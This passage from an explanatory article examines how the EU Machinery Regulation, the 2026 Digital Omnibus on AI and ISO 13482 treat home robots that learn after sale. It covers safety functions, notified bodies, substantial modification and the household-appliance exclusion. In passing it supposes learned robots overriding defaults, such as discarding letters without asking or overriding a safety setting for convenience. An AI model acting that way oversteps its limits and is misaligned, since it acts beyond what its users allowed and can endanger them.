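The second requirement comes close to a legal ban on dangerous overrides. It permits learning that creates no hazard, which the regulation defines as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A robot that learned to throw away letters without asking would have overridden a default, but it probably wouldn't have broken this rule.

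The regulation is stricter when the safety function itself learns. It puts such systems in a separate category. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of the EU's machinery expert group, state that manufacturers of products in that category must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. A learned system that decides when the robot must brake for the stairs would seem to belong in this category, but a fixed speed cap would not, even if the policy beneath it kept learning. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learning out of the safety layer.

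Nguyen and colleagues complain that robot-safety standards are written for fixed behaviour and include no clear way to recertify a machine as it changes. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to consider future learning in advance. But it defines a "substantial modification" as a change the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a robot that learns as its manufacturer intended has not been substantially modified, however many updates it has had.

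The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, has since changed how these rules fit with the AI Act by amending both laws. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the European Commission must add them by 2 August 2028, and that manufacturers should not normally need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

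The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or better performance don't qualify. Software that learns how quickly a family likes its laundry delivered seems to be a convenience, but it could override a default that keeps people safe, so engineers can't use the legal category to decide which learned components to test.

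### Whether a home robot is covered

Like the 2021 proposal, the final regulation has an exclusion that may cover household robots. Article 2 excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use which are not electrically operated furniture" if they come under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directive. An ordinary robot vacuum probably fits that description, and one with a wireless connection could come under the radio directive.

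A humanoid that folds laundry is harder to classify. It does chores in a home, which supports treating it as an appliance. But it can move through the house, lift heavy things and learn new tasks, so its risks are closer to those of the machines the regulation was written for. The article on definitions doesn't define "household appliance". In April 2026, the expert group was still working on an official guide to the regulation. The case for excluding a similar robot would be weaker if it were sold for use in a care home or by a cleaning company, because its intended use wouldn't be domestic.

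ISO 13482, the main international safety standard for such robots, is also changing. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. In July 2025, ISO registered the final draft of a new edition for formal approval, which will cover service robots for personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. It sets safety requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety, which concerns whether protective systems work when needed. ISO's summary of the draft doesn't mention robots that learn after sale. A separate standard, ISO 25874, is meant to set safety requirements common to service and industrial robots, but it was still a working draft in April 2026.
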